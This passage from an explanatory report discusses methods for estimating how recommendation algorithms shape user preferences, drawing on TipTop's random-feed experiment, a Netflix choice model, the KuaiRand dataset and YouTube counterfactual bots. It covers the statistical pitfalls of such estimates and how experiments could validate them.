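Giving both groups the same algorithm doesn't give them the same feed, because the algorithm also responds to their histories. Suppose two groups have identical, unchanged tastes and click 30 per cent of the political videos they are shown and 20 per cent of the cooking videos. One group's earlier treatment filled its history with politics, so the algorithm now shows it 80 per cent political videos, while the other group gets 40 per cent, with cooking videos making up the rest of each feed. The overall click rates are then 28 and 24 per cent, and an analyst could mistake the 4-point difference for a change in taste.

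The cleanest remedy is to show everyone slates drawn from the same pool in the same proportions, without personalisation, for a short period. Each group's choices then reflect its own preferences and expectations. If a platform doesn't want to show users such poor recommendations, it can use one of several compromises:

- It can freeze the profiles that the algorithm uses at their values from before the experiment, so that new behaviour doesn't alter the recommendations. This works less well as the profiles become out of date.
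- It can show a treated user the slates that the algorithm chose for a similar untreated user.
- It can personalise for clusters of similar users, with treated and untreated people in every cluster. Both groups then receive nearly the same recommendations, provided the clusters are large.

TipTop's records run until March 2024, three months after the random feeds ended. Researchers could use them to compare the two groups' later behaviour, but the personalised algorithm would start each group with recommendations based on a very different year. Showing everyone the same random posts for a few days in January would have made the comparison much clearer.

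### How long the groups have to differ

Most experiments on commercial platforms are too short to detect slow changes in preferences. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. Participants agreed that effects rarely change sign over time but can change greatly in size. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. In a long experiment that varied the number of ads on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

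Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that weakened the signals used to demote clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, the affected users were more active than the control group, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

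These results measure use, and tastes could change more slowly or more quickly. In the earlier example of a user whose interest in politics kept 98 per cent of its value each week, switching to a neutral feed after a year would produce a gap of only 0.08 in the first month, but 0.61 after eleven months. If preferences on TipTop changed that slowly, little of the effect would have appeared in the first month. The paper's behavioural results come from that month, so the remaining ten months of records could be more informative about preferences.

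### Netflix's model of choice

A platform can also use small random variations in its recommendations to estimate what would happen under very different ones. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, did this for Netflix, with data on about 2 million US users over 35 days and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. On each day, a user either watches one title or watches nothing on Netflix. The value of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

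$$v_{ijt}=A_{it}B_j^\top+\sum_{r}\beta_{jr}\,\mathbf{1}\{j\in C_{irt}\}+\varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

The vector $A_{it}$ is the user's current preference state, which a neural network calculates from everything they have watched. $B_j$ contains the title's learned features. The next term adds a bonus $\beta_{jr}$ if the title appears in a prominent part $r$ of the home page, such as the large billboard at the top. The last term is random, with an assumed distribution that leads to a logit rule.

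Netflix recommends titles it predicts people will like, so if Marta watches a recommended political drama, she might have found it anyway. The model therefore compares cases where the recommender had the same information but showed different titles, which happens partly because it randomises some recommendations to learn from the results. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that once they account for the recommender's information about the user, title and history, the remaining variation in recommendations is unrelated to what the user wants that day. They obtained similar recommendation bonuses when they used data from a randomised experiment instead.

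That experiment also tested the model's predictions. It lasted five weeks and had eight treatment groups of about 1 million users each. In each group, Netflix showed one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and other titles less often. The researchers calculated *diversion ratios*, the shares of the demoted titles' lost viewings that went to each alternative. For example, if the demoted titles lose 100 viewings, and viewers replace 30 of them with a particular series and 50 with nothing on Netflix, the ratios are 0.3 and 0.5. The model's predicted ratios correlated at 0.86 with those in the experiment and explained 73 per cent of their variation.

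The researchers then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% |
| Popularity ranking | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |

Engagement here means the probability that a user watches something on a given day. The random recommender did little to increase the variety of titles watched overall, while the other two reduced it considerably. The estimated loss of engagement from random recommendations is much smaller than TipTop's 35 per cent fall in viewing time, but one is a probability of watching and the other is an amount of time. Netflix users can also still search or continue a series they have started, whereas TipTop's users get most of their posts from the feed.

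People who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than average users who aren't, and the model also separates the reasons for this difference. Existing taste accounts for 51.3 per cent of it. The effect a recommendation would have on anyone accounts for 6.8 per cent, and the remaining 41.9 per cent comes from directing recommendations to people who respond to them especially strongly. An analyst who treated every viewing as evidence of taste alone would therefore wrongly attribute nearly half of the difference to taste.

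There are good reasons to be cautious about using the model to estimate natural trajectories, even though it contains a preference state that changes over time. In the model, a recommendation can change $A_{it}$ only if the user watches something, so repeated exposure to a title that the user ignores has no lasting effect. The bonus is also the same for every user. Random variation in recommendations can help identify how past viewing affects later choices, but Zielnicki and colleagues say they are less concerned with separating that effect from lasting differences between people than with modelling how preferences evolve. The experiment tested which titles people choose when the home page changes, not whether the model predicts what they would come to like after a year of random recommendations.

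### Random videos in ordinary feeds

Researchers outside the platforms can use data from a more limited form of randomisation. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a public dataset from the video platform Kuaishou. Over two weeks, the platform inserted randomly chosen videos into users' normal feeds millions of times, without the users' knowledge. The dataset records 12 kinds of response, including clicks, viewing time and additions to favourites.

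These responses help estimate current preferences because the recommender didn't choose the inserted videos to suit the user. An analyst can fit a choice model to ordinary logs and test it on the random videos, or use those videos to compare models that predict the ordinary logs equally well. The data can also help estimate the immediate effect of one video. If some users randomly received a political video and others a recipe at the same point, a difference in what they chose next would be evidence that the video affected their choice.

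Such effects are probably very small. Suppose one political video raises the chance that a user's next choice is political from 30 to 30.1 per cent. By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 3.4 million random insertions of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. The effect of a long run of political videos would be much easier to detect, but sparse randomisation almost never produces such a run. If one video in 200 were random, the probability of 30 random videos in a row would be about $10^{-69}$, and importance weighting can't recover information from sequences that never occurred.

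An analyst could approximate the effect of a random feed by adding up many one-video effects, but only by assuming that each video has the same effect in a random feed as in a personalised one. For example, Marta might see a single political video as an interruption when it appears among her favourite recipes, but find it the most interesting video in a feed with 29 other random ones.

### Bots that copy real users

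Researchers without access to a platform can use automated accounts to see how its recommendations depend on an account's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) did this on YouTube with bots that first copied the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying the user, while "counterfactual bots" followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. The University of Pennsylvania's *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* reports that relying only on recommendations led to more moderate viewing than the real users' own choices did.

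This is useful evidence about what YouTube recommended. If 60 per cent of Marta's viewing is political, and a bot that takes over her history and follows the recommendations gets only 40 per cent, her own choices are adding politics beyond what the recommender would have led her to. But the bot starts from her history, and earlier recommendations may have helped give her the taste that now leads her to watch more politics than YouTube recommends.

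Bots can't show how recommendations change preferences, because they have no preferences and choose videos by a rule that stays the same whatever they watch. They can, however, help outside researchers who want to simulate the deployed policy. These researchers need to know which slates the policy would produce after each history, and bots can collect examples.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly the recommendations adapted when a bot switched from partisan to moderate videos. The sidebar adapted quickly, but the home page took longer. So in a same-feed comparison on such a site, the groups could keep seeing different home pages for some time after the experimenter gave them the same algorithm.

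### Checking a learned baseline against a randomised group

To validate a natural trajectory directly, researchers would fit a user dynamics model to ordinary logs, predict how preferences develop under a neutral policy, and compare the prediction with the preferences of users randomly assigned to that policy. Each of the following studies provides part of this test.

| Study | What varied at random | Duration | What the researchers could compare |
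|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | The whole feed | 11 months, with main results from the first | Use, sharing and surveyed attitudes |
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Number and ranking of ads | Usually about 3 months | Clicks by people with different histories on the same page |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Prominence of categories of titles | 5 weeks | Predicted and actual viewing choices |
| *KuaiRand* | Single videos in ordinary feeds | 2 weeks | Responses to videos the recommender didn't choose |

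None of these four studies carries out the whole test. The Netflix study checks a model against an experiment, but only on what users choose. The TipTop experiment has a neutral group, but Kalra's model treats tastes as fixed.

A 21-month experiment at Pandora suggests that the test would be worth running before anyone relied on a model's estimates. The experiment varied how many ads listeners heard, and researchers compared the true effects with estimates from observational data. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a wide range of methods, including detailed statistical controls and comparisons of the same people over time, often produced biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. Estimating a change in taste is probably harder, because a platform can't observe taste directly, as it can listening time.

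A biased model can still be good enough for choosing between policies. Two organisations at the workshop had used observational data to predict long-term outcomes from short-term ones, and found that launch decisions based on these predictions usually agreed with those based on the real outcomes. Similarly, in the simulated tests by Carroll and colleagues, the model ranked the penalised recommender correctly but greatly underestimated how much better it was.

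Researchers could run a fuller test with TipTop's records. They could train a model on the control group's logs, which include some random posts because the platform normally mixes a few into personalised feeds. They would then simulate the treated group's policy, including its draws from around the average user's preferences, and predict what treated users would share in each of the eleven months. The model would need to let simulated users leave the app, or it would miss the 35 per cent fall in use. Even correct predictions of sharing would not show that the estimated preferences were right, because the two groups saw different posts. Showing that would require a new experiment that ended by giving both groups the same slates and asking them the same questions.
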